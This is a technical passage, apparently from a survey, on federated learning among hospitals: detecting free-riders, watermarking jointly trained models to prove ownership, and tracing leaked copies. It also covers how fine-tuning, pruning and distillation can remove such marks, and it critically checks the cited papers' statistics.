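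Tests with five participants included one Maverick and one free-rider. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a free-rider as more suspicious than an honest participant. CELM scored 1.00 on both clothing and object images, and ShapFed scored 0.97 on both. CGSV, which compares each update with the average, scored 0.79 on clothing and 0.08 on objects, so on objects it nearly always ranked honest participants as more suspicious than the free-rider. Averaged over several thresholds, CELM's false alarm rate was 8% on clothing and 11% on objects, compared with 23% and 7% for ShapFed. Weighting updates by CELM's scores raised accuracy on the rare object classes from 40% under plain averaging to 61%.

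The free-rider in these tests was a participant with few classes, all of them common elsewhere. A score of 1.00 therefore shows that CELM recognises redundant data. Ukaye and colleagues do not consider participants who try to corrupt the process. CELM also fixes participants' scores after the first 5% of rounds, so a hospital that trained honestly for ten of 200 rounds and then stopped would keep its score to the end.

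### Small datasets, copies and collusion

*Rewarding the Heroes* counts participants with low-quality, redundant or negligible data as free-riders. By that standard, a small hospital that trained on every scan it had could be a free-rider. A consortium has to decide whether it requires effort or results from its members. If it requires effort, the server's test examples or the tables of counts are better evidence than a contribution score, and a watermark that a participant embedded while training may be too. If it requires results, the agreement should set a minimum contribution and specify what happens to an honest member that falls short, particularly where money depends on the score, as on open training networks.

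Even an exact Shapley value handles duplicated data poorly. Suppose hospital C holds a copy of B's scans instead of contributing nothing. The joint model still earns 120, but C now gets 23.3, B's payment falls from 50 to 23.3, and A's rises from 70 to 73.3. The formula gives B and C equal payments because either could replace the other. Identifying who copied whom requires records of where the scans came from.

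Hospitals can collude by submitting copies of one genuine update. For example, one hospital trains on real scans and gives its update to three others, which add a little noise and send it in as their own. These updates don't resemble a replay of the shared model, and they contain real evidence about tumours. S2-WEF kept an F1 score above 0.95 with up to four free-riders among ten participants, but those free-riders faked their updates from past shared models. Neither Nakamura nor the two studies by Ukaye and colleagues tested free-riders who share one genuine update. A detector that searches for near-duplicates might catch them, but it might also flag honest hospitals with similar patients.

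Secure aggregation would hide the individual updates that all these detectors need, so Recasens and colleagues suggest splitting the work between two servers, one that can identify who sent each update and another that examines the updates without names. This protects the hospitals only if the two operators don't collude.

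## How can the participants prove that a model is theirs?

Suppose a software company starts selling a cancer detector that performs much like the ten hospitals' joint model. The hospitals suspect it is a copy, but the company says it trained the detector itself. Similar answers are weak evidence of copying, because two good detectors should agree on most scans. The hospitals need to find something in the model that independent training would almost never produce. A watermark can serve this purpose, but the hospitals have to add it during training.

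### Bits in the parameters, answers to triggers

A parameter watermark is a string of secret bits that the owner can read from the model's parameters. For each bit $j$, the owner draws a secret list of weights $e_j$ and computes a weighted sum of some of the parameters $w$:

$$b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot e_j > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If three parameters are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.3 and the secret weights are 1, −1 and −1, the weighted sum is 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the bit is 1. An owner who wants the bit to be 0 adds a training penalty that pushes the sum below zero. To check a suspect model, the owner needs its parameters, which a company that only sells answers through an online service is unlikely to hand over.

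A trigger-set watermark is a backdoor that the owner plants on purpose by training the model to give chosen answers to a list of secret inputs. An ordinary model would be unlikely to give those answers. For example, the hospitals could train their model to answer "healthy" to one picture of random noise and "tumour" to another. They can check for the watermark using only queries, so the method works on an online service. However, a hospital that plants triggers is doing what a poisoner does, so its partners may be unable to tell the difference.

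The two kinds complement each other. The hospitals could first query the service with their triggers and, if enough answers match, ask a court to order the company to disclose the parameters.

### How convincing is a match?

An unrelated model will match part of any mark by luck. If each of $N$ bits or triggers matches with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least $m$ matches is

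$$p = \sum_{i=m}^{N}\binom{N}{i} q^i (1-q)^{N-i}$$

For bits, $q$ is 1/2. An unrelated model should match about 32 bits of a 64-bit mark, and the chance that it matches 52 or more is about 2.3 in ten million. For triggers, $q$ is one divided by the number of possible answers. If a detector's only possible answers are "tumour" and "healthy", $q$ is again 1/2, so the hospitals would need 52 matches out of 64 triggers for equally strong evidence. With ten possible answers, 22 matches out of 64 would be slightly stronger evidence.

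The 2.3 in ten million chance of a false match applies to testing one mark on one model. If the hospitals run $T$ independent tests, each with a false-match probability of $p$, the chance of at least one false match is $1-(1-p)^T$.

| Number of tests | Chance that at least one unrelated model matches 52 of 64 bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000023% |
| 10,000 | 0.23% |
| 1,000,000 | 20% |
| 10,000,000 | 90% |

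Ten hospitals would run a million tests if each compared its own mark with just 100,000 published models. They would then have a one-in-five chance of making at least one false claim, an ownership claim that passes the test although nobody copied the model. Requiring 57 matching bits instead of 52 would reduce that chance to about 1 in 26,000, but the hospitals would miss genuine copies in which more than seven bits had changed.

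Inventing a mark after obtaining the model is even easier. Trying random secrets until one matches 52 bits takes about 4.4 million attempts on average, which a computer can do quickly. The hospitals should therefore register their secrets before training starts, in a form that keeps them secret but prevents later changes.

### A mark planted by the aggregator

The simplest arrangement is for the aggregator to plant one mark for everybody. Tekgul, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *WAFFLE*, designed this for companies that train a model on their customers' phones and own the result. They trust the aggregator but not the phones. It proceeds as follows:

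1. The aggregator creates 100 images of random noise and adds one of ten simple patterns to each. Each pattern stands for one class, so the model might have to call every image with a certain pattern a bird. This requires no training data, which the aggregator doesn't have.
2. Before the first round, it trains the random starting model on these images until every answer is as planned.
3. In each round, it averages the participants' models as usual and then briefly retrains the average on the 100 images.
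4. It sends the retrained model to the participants, so every version they ever receive contains the mark.

In tests with 100 participants, the final models gave the planned answer for 98.5% to 99.75% of the triggers. Accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points, and computation increased by about 3%.

Planting the mark only once doesn't work. When the aggregator planted it only before training, training on the participants' data largely erased it, and the final models gave 14% to 31% of the planned answers. If the aggregator planted it only at the end, a dishonest participant could keep the model from the round before, which is almost as accurate and has no mark.

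Tekgul and colleagues count 47 matches out of 100 as proof, because a model that guesses among ten classes would do this well less than once in $2^{64}$ attempts. That calculation treats the 100 answers as independent, which is doubtful because ten images share each pattern. In the extreme case, an unrelated model would give the same answer for all ten images with the same pattern, leaving only ten independent guesses. It would then pass the test if at least five were correct, which happens about once in 600 attempts. Even so, it would match all ten patterns only once in ten billion attempts, so the models' scores of around 99% are still convincing. The threshold of 47% is probably too low, and the hospitals could set a better one by running the triggers on many unrelated detectors.

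A mark that only the aggregator knows gives the hospitals little protection from the aggregator's operator, who could use the mark to claim the whole model. Tekgul and colleagues suggest that the aggregator could give each co-owner its own subset of the triggers, but they leave this for future work and warn that the number of triggers grows with the number of owners. Separate subsets also wouldn't help against a dishonest operator, who would know all of them.

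The aggregator cannot plant a watermark when the participants' updates are homomorphically encrypted, because it combines them without being able to read them or the resulting model. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2022) point this out in *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning* and have a participant plant the triggers instead.

### A mark planted by each participant

Li, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *FedIPR*, let every participant plant its own mark and check it without help from the others. Before training, hospital $k$ draws its target bits, its lists of weights and a trigger set, and keeps them all secret. The triggers are ordinary pictures with small, deliberate changes. During local training, the hospital minimises three errors at once:

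$$L_k = L_{\text{data}} + \alpha_k L_{\text{trigger}} + \beta_k L_{\text{bits}}$$

$L_{\text{data}}$ is the error on its scans and $L_{\text{trigger}}$ the error on its trigger set. The numbers $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ set how much effort goes into the marks. The last error measures how far the secret sums are from the desired signs:

$$L_{\text{bits}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\max\big(\mu - t_{kj}\,(w \cdot e_{kj}),\, 0\big)$$

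Here $t_{kj}$ is +1 for a target bit of 1 and −1 for a target bit of 0. The error is zero once every sum has the right sign and lies at least $\mu$ away from zero. Li and colleagues place the bits in the scale parameters of the normalisation layers. Each of these parameters multiplies the output of one channel. The hospital then sends in its model as usual, and the aggregator averages it with the others without knowing the secrets.

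Averaging dilutes the mark, as it does a poisoned update. A weighted sum over the average model equals the average of the same sum over the ten hospitals' models. Suppose the sum in the shared model is +0.30 and hospital A needs it to be negative. A trains its copy until the sum is −0.10, while the other nine leave it unchanged. The average is +0.26, so the bit is still wrong. If A trains its copy to −0.10 in every round, the shared sum falls to +0.224 after the second round and becomes negative after the fourteenth. This works as long as training on the other hospitals' scans doesn't push the sum back up. In Li and colleagues' experiments, participants could read nearly all of their bits within 30 rounds.

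*Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier scheme in which a participant speeds this up by enlarging its updates. Attackers use a similar method to plant a backdoor in one round, so a limit on the size of updates would block both.

Robust averaging rules weaken triggers. With ten participants and 80 triggers each, Li and colleagues found that 98.8% of triggers worked under plain averaging, 79.8% under Multi-Krum and 63.3% under a trimmed mean. With ten classes, even 63.3% would be practically impossible by luck. At least 97.5% of the bits embedded in the parameters survived every rule tested, so hospitals that use robust averaging should prefer parameter marks or use both.

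*PPFL-RDSN* (2025), a system for reconstructing images, keeps averaging from diluting the mark by giving all participants the same secret key. The key selects a small set of parameters, and every participant shifts them in the same way, by much less than the ordinary noise in its update. The common shift survives averaging, so the mark becomes clear only in the shared model. The method can mark a model as the group's, but it cannot show that any particular hospital took part, because all ten hold the key.

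### How many marks fit into one model?

Marks can also cancel each other out. Suppose hospitals A and B happen to use the same secret weights, and A wants the bits 010 while B wants 101. One hospital then pushes each of the three sums up while the other pushes it down, so no set of parameters can satisfy both. Different secret weights avoid this direct conflict, but the parameters can still hold only a limited number of bits.

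Li and colleagues derive the limit for $K$ participants that each put $N$ bits into the same $M$ parameters. All the bits are correct if

$$t_{kj}\,(w \cdot e_{kj}) > 0 \qquad \text{for every participant } k \text{ and bit } j$$

This makes $KN$ conditions. Write $a_i$ for the $i$-th of the lists $t_{kj}e_{kj}$. If no list is a combination of the others, the equations $w \cdot a_i = 1$ always have a common solution, and that solution satisfies every condition because 1 is positive. In $M$ dimensions, at most $M$ lists can be independent in this sense, and randomly drawn lists almost always are when there are no more than $M$ of them. All the marks therefore fit if

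$$KN \le M$$

If there are more bits than parameters, one can still choose $M$ independent conditions and satisfy all of them. The other $KN - M$ bits will be right about half the time, since their targets are random. The share of correct bits, $\eta$, can therefore reach on average at least

$$\eta \ge \frac{M + \frac{1}{2}(KN - M)}{KN} = \frac{KN + M}{2KN}$$

If ten hospitals each embed 100 bits in the same 600 parameters, they can set 600 of the 1,000 bits correctly and will match about 200 of the other 400 by chance, or 80% overall. A hospital that reads 80 of its 100 bits correctly still has good evidence that the model is its own, because the probability of matching at least that many by chance is about 5.6 in ten billion. But if each hospital used only 60 bits, all of them would fit, and the probability of matching all 60 by chance would be less than one in $10^{18}$. Li and colleagues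 therefore recommend marks of $M/K$ bits, where $M$ is the number of parameters and $K$ is the number of participants.

The table compares the formula with one of their experiments, in which ten participants with different mixtures of data trained an image classifier. The network had 896 suitable parameters, or about 90 per participant.

| Bits per participant | Total bits | Share correct according to the formula | Share correct in the test |
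|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 1,000 | at least 94.8% | 99.6% |
| 150 | 1,500 | at least 79.9% | 94.2% |
| 200 | 2,000 | at least 72.4% | 87.1% |
| 300 | 3,000 | at least 64.9% | 75.4% |

The result in the first row is slightly limited because the proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, not whether a model with those parameters can also recognise images. *Towards Practical Watermark for Deep Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (2021) defines capacity more practically, as the largest number of keys a model can hold before its performance drops by a chosen amount, and estimates it by experiment.

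Accuracy can fall noticeably. Li and colleagues measured a drop from 76.5% to 74.3% when 20 participants each planted 100 bits in a classifier for 100 kinds of objects. This is slightly more than the 2% they give as the maximum loss. When each participant planted 100 triggers instead, accuracy was 76.3%.

Li and colleagues estimate that each participant needs more than 40 bits, so ten hospitals would need just over 400 parameters of the right kind, which leaves plenty of room. Ten thousand phones would need more than 400,000, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is hard to use on that scale. No similar formula limits trigger sets. In one test, 20 participants planted 300 triggers each, and the model gave the planned answer to 98.9% of them. But Gu, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLClear* that trigger sets can also collide when two participants use similar patterns but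 assign different answers to them.

### A mark that people can see

FLClear is mainly a response to an aggregator that claims sole ownership of the model. Each participant chooses a recognisable picture, such as a logo, as its mark, and recovers it by running the network backwards. In reverse, a layer that normally computes $y = xW^\top + b$ from an input $x$ uses the same parameters $W$ and $b$ to compute $(y-b)W$. Because a classifier turns a picture into one score per class, the reversed network turns one number per class into a picture.

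The participant draws a secret vector with one number per class and trains the parameters so that the network classifies images correctly when run forward. When run in reverse, the network must turn the secret vector and vectors very close to it into the chosen picture, and turn less similar vectors into something else. To check a suspect model, the participant needs its parameters, the secret vector, and some averages and variances saved during training. The participant then looks at the recovered picture and computes its similarity to the original, where 1 means identical.

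Gu and colleagues tested this with 10 to 50 participants. Similarity stayed above 0.9 on most of the four image datasets and fell from 0.91 to 0.88 on the hardest. They write in their introduction that similarity consistently exceeds 0.9, which is too strong because some other tests also gave values between 0.8 and 0.9.

A judge would probably find a recovered logo more persuasive than a table of bits. However, a logo doesn't provide a probability of a false match, and the scheme still needs a similarity threshold. A threshold of 0.9 rejected every forgery in the paper's tests, but it would also reject a genuine mark that scores 0.88. Participants could calculate the probability of a false match if they used a picture that encodes bits as black and white squares. In a separate test, pictures of up to 784 grey or 3,072 colour bits had only 0.65% to 2.44% of their bits wrong after recovery.

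Gu and colleagues say the marks do not collide because random secret vectors point in different directions. This is plausible for their tests, which used 10 or 100 classes. But if a detector's only answers were "tumour" and "healthy", each hospital's secret vector would have just two numbers and so point in a direction in a plane. Even if ten hospitals spaced their directions evenly, neighbours would be 36 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.81. Their marks might well interfere, and the paper has no test with so few classes.

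### Marks in split federated learning

In split federated learning, the server trains the later layers, as in split learning, and also averages the participants' copies of the first layers, so neither side controls the whole model. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the participants' part had about 83,500 parameters and the server's about 11 million. The server therefore also has a claim to the model, and their scheme, RISE, lets both sides embed ownership marks in it.

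Each side uses the kind of mark it can plant. The server controls most of the parameters and computes the error, so it adds a penalty like FedIPR's to write bits into its normalisation layers. The hospitals cannot change how the server computes the error, but they control their scans and labels. Each hospital adds a secret pattern to a small share of its scans and labels those scans with a class of its choice. Ordinary training then embeds these triggers in both parts of the model.

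The table gives results for a classifier of ten kinds of objects.

| Participants | Accuracy without marks | Accuracy with marks | Participants' triggers that worked | Server's bits correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.9% | 81.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 30 | 77.9% | 77.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| 50 | 75.3% | 74.6% | 93.9% | 100% |

Planting both kinds of mark did not make either noticeably harder to detect. Results were worse on harder tasks. With one network and 100 classes, only 69.9% of the triggers worked. With another network on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, accuracy fell from 47.5% to 44.0%, although the text says differences stayed within 2%.

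Tang and colleagues also adapted FedIPR to this setting. With 50 participants and pictures of objects, 67.1% of FedIPR's triggers worked, compared with 93.9% for RISE. They report an even larger advantage for RISE on pictures of clothing, but its trigger results there are identical to those for objects and contradict a figure elsewhere in the paper, so only the comparison on objects seems reliable.

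The paper's significance tests are also less informative than the binomial formula. For 20 and 50 participants, they give the triggers a $p$-value of 0.0079. This is the smallest value the test can produce when comparing five results with five others, so it probably reflects the number of runs rather than the strength of the marks. A hospital that cited this value in court would appear to have a false-match rate of nearly one in a hundred, when its actual evidence may be far stronger.

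### Who can prove what to whom?

A match shows that a model probably descends from one that the claimant marked. The usefulness of this evidence depends on who disputes the claim.

| Dispute | Suitable mark | What a match supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group against an outsider | A mark with a shared key, or one from a trusted aggregator | The outsider's model comes from the joint model | Whether a member gave the outsider permission |
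| One member against an outsider | The member's own mark | The same, and that the member took part | Whether the member may act alone |
| One member against the group or the aggregator | The member's own mark in the joint model | The member took part, so nobody else trained the model alone | How much the member contributed and what share it is due |

The group has the strongest case against an outsider, who normally has no innocent explanation for the mark. *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and Liew, 2021) criticises most proposals for neglecting how to convince a judge once the mark is planted. If the hospitals reveal their triggers in court, the company can then block those inputs. The hospitals could plant several sets of triggers and reveal one at a time. *FedZKP* (2023) instead proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without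 revealing the secret behind it.

A single hospital can run the same technical test against the company if it planted its own mark. Whether it may sue without the others depends on the consortium's agreement. If the mark came from the aggregator instead, the hospital would need the operator's cooperation, which could be a problem if the operator leaked the model.

A member's mark gives the other hospitals good evidence that the member took part, but poor evidence that it contributed anything useful. Li and colleagues suggest using marks to detect free-riders. In their test, the bits of two free-riders matched about 50% of the time, as expected from chance. However, these free-riders only returned old or noisy models and did not try to plant marks. A smarter one could train the model only on its mark, without using any scans. In Tang and colleagues' version of the test, one free-rider searched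 the model for existing triggers and tried to pass them off as its own. This worked only 18.5% of the time, but that free-rider didn't try planting triggers either.

If a hospital leaves early, its proof may weaken as the others keep training. The aggregator's triggers largely disappeared when it planted them only before training, and a departed hospital's triggers could disappear in the same way. The loss may be smaller if the hospital leaves late, when parameters change less. Bits in the normalisation layers seem safer, since Li and colleagues could still read all of them after 50 more passes of training without the mark.

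If one of the ten participants claims to have trained the model alone, the other nine can point to their own marks in it as evidence against the claim. But every copy contains the same ten marks, so tracing a leak would require a different mark in each copy.

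## How can a leaked copy be traced to the participant who leaked it?

Suppose the ten hospitals have proved that a software company is selling their joint model. Every copy contains the same marks, whether the group shares them or a single hospital planted them, so the hospitals cannot tell from the marks which of them supplied the company. Asking each hospital to look for its own mark would not help, because innocent hospitals would find theirs, and the guilty one has no reason to reveal its secrets or even to have planted a mark.

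To make a leak traceable, the aggregator usually puts a different mark in each hospital's copy and records which hospital received which mark. Cryptographers call this traitor tracing. Each copy needs to hold only its recipient's mark, so the marks don't have to share space in one copy.

### A different copy for each participant

Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *FedTracker*, built one of the first such schemes for federated learning. Before training, the aggregator chooses a string of 128 bits for each participant, making even the two most similar strings as different as it can. Each round then has four steps:

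1. The aggregator averages the participants' models as usual.
2. It briefly trains the average on a shared set of triggers, which can later prove that a suspect model came from the group.
3. It makes one copy per participant and adjusts the normalisation layers of each copy until they hold that participant's bits.
4. It sends out the copies.

To trace a leak, the aggregator gives each participant $i$ a score:

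$$s_i = \sum_{j} \min\big(\delta,\; f_{ij}\,(w \cdot a_{ij})\big)$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is +1 or −1 depending on the bit, and $w \cdot a_{ij}$ is the secret weighted sum of parameters that stores it. A bit whose sum clearly has the right sign counts for more in a participant's score than one whose sum barely does, up to the limit $\delta$. The participant with the highest score is the suspect.

In tests with 10 to 50 participants, the correct participant always had the highest score. The shared triggers caused more problems. Accuracy fell from 86–90% to 21–33% when Shao and colleagues planted them with the older method WAFFLE in networks with normalisation layers. They avoided this by freezing those layers during step 2 and removing any part of a training step that would undo what the model had learned so far. They report that the remaining drop in accuracy was at most 1%, but their tables show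 a drop from 86.1% without marks to 84.3% with them for one network with 50 participants.

The aggregator needs a suspect model's parameters to read these bits. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Leaked the Model?*, tried to trace leaks with triggers instead. Simply giving each participant different triggers failed. With 100 participants and ten classes, at least 87% of participants had marks that collided with someone else's, mainly because 100 participants had to share ten possible answers. Their solution is a temporary output layer:

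1. The aggregator gives each participant a key and uses a ready-made network to hide the key in 500 pictures unrelated to the task.
2. It takes the last layer off the participant's copy and attaches a decoder with at least one output per participant.
3. It trains the rest of the copy so that pictures with participant 7's key activate output 7. A penalty keeps the parameters close to those of the shared model.
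4. It puts the original last layer back and sends out the copy.

To trace a leak, the aggregator attaches the decoder to the suspect model and tests it on every participant's trigger pictures. In tests with 40 and 100 participants, this always identified the leaker, and the model's accuracy fell by 0.03 to 2.34 percentage points. With 600 participants, only 73% of the triggers worked, but tracing was still always correct. In a comparison after one round of marking, tracing without the decoder was correct only 6% of the time.

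Yu and colleagues' test requires attaching a decoder to the model, which nobody can do when the model runs on someone else's server and returns only answers, although they write that the test doesn't need access to the parameters. For that case they suggest adding a trigger set shared by all copies, which would prove ownership but not identify the leaker.

### Tracing when the aggregator cannot read the model

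Both schemes need an aggregator that can read and edit the joint model. This is possible under secure aggregation if the protocol reveals the combined result, but not under homomorphic encryption. *FedCIP* (Liang and Wang, 2023) is a scheme designed for encrypted updates, in which everyone receives the same model and the participants plant the marks.

The aggregator divides training into cycles and selects some participants for each one, say five of the ten hospitals. Each of the five writes a new mark into its own region of the parameters, replacing its old one. The marks in a leaked model therefore show which cycle it came from, and the five hospitals active in that cycle become suspects. If a model from another cycle leaks, the leaker should be in both groups. With $K$ participants, a share $C$ selected per cycle and $n$ leaks, Liang and Wang estimate the number of remaining suspects as

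$$N_t = K\,C^n$$

For ten hospitals and $C = 0.5$, this estimate falls below one after four leaks, at 0.625. It is too optimistic because the leaker is in every group. Each of the other nine hospitals has a 4/9 chance of being in any one group. If the groups are random, four leaks leave the leaker as the only suspect about 68% of the time, and exceeding 95% takes seven leaks.

A hospital that sells the model once would therefore be one of five suspects. If all ten take part in every cycle, as a small consortium probably would, $C$ is 1 and the list of suspects never gets shorter. A leak of the finished model doesn't narrow the list either if everyone receives that model. Liang and Wang showed that participants could replace their marks quickly and read them reliably, but they did not test the tracing. FedCIP is mainly useful against a participant that leaks repeatedly during a long training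 run.

### Tracing from generated images

If the hospitals trained a generator of artificial scans, they might find only its images online. *FedOT* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) traces leaks from such images. Its generators have one part that produces a compressed description of an image and a decoder that turns the description into pixels. Participants train only the first part, so the aggregator can mark each participant's decoder once, before training starts. The decoder then hides 48 bits in every image. The first 16 are the same for everyone and show that the image came from the group's model, and the other 32 identify the participant.

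With five participants and 1,000 images from each, the method attributed 98.12% of images to the correct participant. An error rate of 1.88% is too high for an accusation based on one image, but the hospitals could check many. They should also check many images in the ownership test. Cheng and colleagues report that their threshold of 69% matching bits wrongly accepts 0.1% of unmarked images, but 16 random bits would pass it nearly 4% of the time.

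A leaker could also replace the marked decoder with the public original, which would remove the mark completely. To discourage this, the aggregator first changes the compressed descriptions so that the original decoder produces something like photographic negatives. The table shows the effect on FID, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better.

| Model | FID |
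|---|---|
| Public model before joint training | 22.99 |
| Jointly trained, marked, without the defence | 16.69 |
| Jointly trained, marked, with the defence | 20.37 |
| The same, after the leaker replaces the decoder | 40.54 |
| The same, after the leaker also inverts the colours | 25.07 |

By this measure, a leaker who removes the mark would do better to use the free public model. But the defence takes away more than half of what honest participants gain from joint training, which improved FID by 6.30 without the defence and by 2.62 with it.

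### Participants who combine their copies

Two dishonest hospitals can average their copies, which needs no training data and hardly affects accuracy. One dishonest party that joined under two names can do the same. Suppose hospital A's mark is 110, B's is 011 and C's is 111. When A and B average their copies, the middle bit survives because it is the same in both. The sums that store the other two bits cancel out, so each could read as 0 or 1 depending on small errors. A quarter of the time the result would be 111, the mark of hospital C, which is innocent.

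Longer marks make an exact match with an innocent hospital unlikely, but participants can still weaken the evidence by averaging their models. When Cheng and colleagues averaged two participants' decoders, the share of correct tracing bits fell from about 90% to 68–69%, while accuracy on the shared ownership bits stayed at 95%. An innocent hospital with a random 32-bit mark would match at least 22 bits, or 69%, about 2.5% of the time. With eight innocent hospitals, the chance that at least one matches a given image as well as the colluders do is 18%. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this weakness as widespread among methods for marking image generators.

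Anti-collusion codes are sets of marks chosen so that colluders can still be identified after they combine their copies. Suppose hospitals A to D have the marks 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110, and each copy stores a 1 as a sum of +1 and a 0 as a sum of −1. If A and B average their copies, the four sums become 0, 0, +1 and +1. The aggregator counts only sums near +1 as a 1, so it reads 0011. The zeros in the first and second places identify A and B, because no other pair produces this result.

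*Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2024) lists balanced incomplete block designs among the earlier remedies. These designs apply the same principle but can serve more participants than there are bits. According to *BlackCATT*, most federated tracing schemes do not account for collusion. It lists *Copyright protection framework for federated learning models against collusion attacks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) among the few exceptions.

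The four-bit code works only if the colluders average. If A and B could set each disputed bit separately, they might produce 1111, which points to nobody. Tardos codes avoid this problem. They assume only that each value in the combined model's mark appears in the same place in at least one colluder's mark.

*BlackCATT* uses Tardos codes with triggers, so tracing needs only answers from the suspect model. Every copy has the same triggers but gives different answers to them. For each trigger, the aggregator secretly sets a probability for each possible answer and then draws every hospital's answer at random. If the suspect model gives an answer that had probability $p$, hospital $j$ scores

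$$S_j = \begin{cases} \sqrt{(1-p)/p} & \text{if this was its assigned answer} \\ -\sqrt{p/(1-p)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Sharing a rare answer with the suspect model is therefore strong evidence against a hospital. An innocent hospital's expected score is zero no matter how the colluders combine their copies, because $p\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ equals $(1-p)\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. In the following example, A and B have colluded and C is innocent. T means "tumour" and H means "healthy".

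| Trigger | Assigned to A, B, C | Suspect's answer | $p$ | A scores | B scores | C scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T, H, H | T | 0.1 | +3.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | H, H, T | H | 0.5 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | H, T, H | T | 0.2 | −0.50 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 4 | T, T, T | T | 0.8 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 5 | H, T, T | H | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Total | | | | +5.00 | +2.17 | −2.33 |

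Five triggers are far too few to accuse a participant. With 250 triggers, ten classes and a permitted false accusation rate of one in a million, the formula in *BlackCATT* requires a score of about 141.

The code alone is not enough, because a merged neural network often gives an answer that neither colluder's copy would have given. The aggregator therefore simulates collusion during training by averaging pairs of copies and training them so that the merged model gives one of the two assigned answers. It also adjusts the triggers to make this easier. The next table shows how often the test failed to identify any colluder among 20 participants with the final triggers.

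| Round of the leak | Accuracy, 10 classes | Missed, 2 colluders | Missed, 5 colluders | Accuracy, 100 classes | Missed, 2 colluders | Missed, 5 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 86.5% | 100% | 100% | 68.9% | 72% | 100% |
| 500 | 87.5% | 20% | 94% | 69.4% | 0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 87.6% | 0% | 81% | 69.7% | 0% | 11% |
| 1,500 | 87.6% | 0% | 54% | 70.2% | 0% | 0% |

Two colluders who leak the finished model have little chance of escaping. But if they leak at round 250 in the ten-class test, they lose only about one point of accuracy and escape every time. Tracing with the triggers from that round still missed 63% of such leaks, so the aggregator should make the marks reliable before it sends out any useful model. Tracing also seems harder with fewer classes, so it may work less well for a detector whose only outputs are "tumour" and "healthy". All participants in these tests had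 similar data, unlike most hospitals.

*ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) put Tardos codes into the copies of a model that detects interference with satellite navigation, and limited the chance of naming an innocent participant to one in a thousand per investigation. With ten simulated stations, it traced all 160 copies leaked by a single station and 712 of 720 mixtures of two stations' copies, and named no innocent station. This is better evidence for the hospitals than FedTracker's perfect score, because FedTracker always names whoever scores highest and has no comparable limit on false accusations.

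### An aggregator that leaks or frames

These limits only account for coincidental matches, so they don't protect participants from a dishonest aggregator. In every scheme that gives each participant a different copy, the aggregator knows all the marks and holds all the copies. Its operator could sell hospital A's copy, and the test would correctly find A's mark in it. The operator could also secretly write A's mark into a copy meant for a hospital it was colluding with. Shao and colleagues assume a trusted server, as do Cheng and colleagues, while *BlackCATT* acknowledges that an aggregator might have an incentive to collude.

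In Karim and colleagues' scheme, the aggregator commits to each station's secret code in a registry, so it can't reassign the codes after a leak. Stations can't easily frame one another because they don't know each other's codes. But the scheme doesn't show whether a copy leaked from the server or from its recipient. The recipient can prove in zero knowledge that it holds the credential registered in its name, but not that it kept its copy secret.

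FedCIP reduces this risk because the aggregator handles only encrypted parameters and so has no readable model to sell. But the aggregator still keeps the log of who took part in each cycle, and a false entry could shift suspicion to an innocent hospital. The hospitals could prevent this by signing the log and keeping their own copies.

Even if the aggregator is honest, a match identifies the hospital that received the copy, not the person who leaked it. Someone may have stolen the copy by breaking into the hospital's computers. The first step after a match should therefore be to inspect the records of both the hospital and the aggregator's operator.

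## What can defeat an ownership proof?

A hospital that leaks its copy of the joint model has good reason to remove the ownership mark first, and so does a company that buys the copy. Either could instead leave the mark in place and register a rival claim. Even if no one attacks the mark, the consortium's own defences against poisoning may erase it before anyone needs it to prove ownership.

### Removing the mark

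Fine-tuning continues the training on new data and gradually changes the parameters that hold the mark. Pruning sets the smallest parameters to zero. Overwriting plants a second mark by the same method to try to destroy the first. Distillation is the most thorough, because the new model learns only from the old one's answers and need not share any of its parameters. Bits stored in the old parameters are then lost, and triggers survive only if the thief's queries pick them up.

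In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how well fingerprints withstand such changes. A fingerprint is a distinctive behaviour that a model already has, not one that someone planted. They made 12 copies of each of four image classifiers, altered most of the copies, and compared two versions of their own method with older methods. The table shows how many copies FIT-Print and four of the older methods recognised.

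| Model tested | IPGuard | ModelDiff | Zest | SAC | FIT-Print |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned copy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruned copy | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Distilled copy | 50% | 50% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Copy adapted to a new task | not applicable | 100% | not applicable | 0% | 100% |
| Unrelated model (false alarm) | 31% | 4% | 8% | 40% | 0% |

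Fine-tuning and pruning hardly helped the thief, but distillation defeated three of the older methods at least half the time. SAC's perfect score on distilled copies is weak evidence, because it also wrongly identified 40% of unrelated models as copies. FIT-Print had an advantage in this test because it builds its fingerprint using copies altered in these kinds of ways.

Overwriting a mark with a second one seems to be a poor way to remove it. *EmbTracker* (2026), a scheme for marking language models, reports that the original mark still worked well after a participant planted another in the same way. The model then held both marks, so the participant could also claim to own it.

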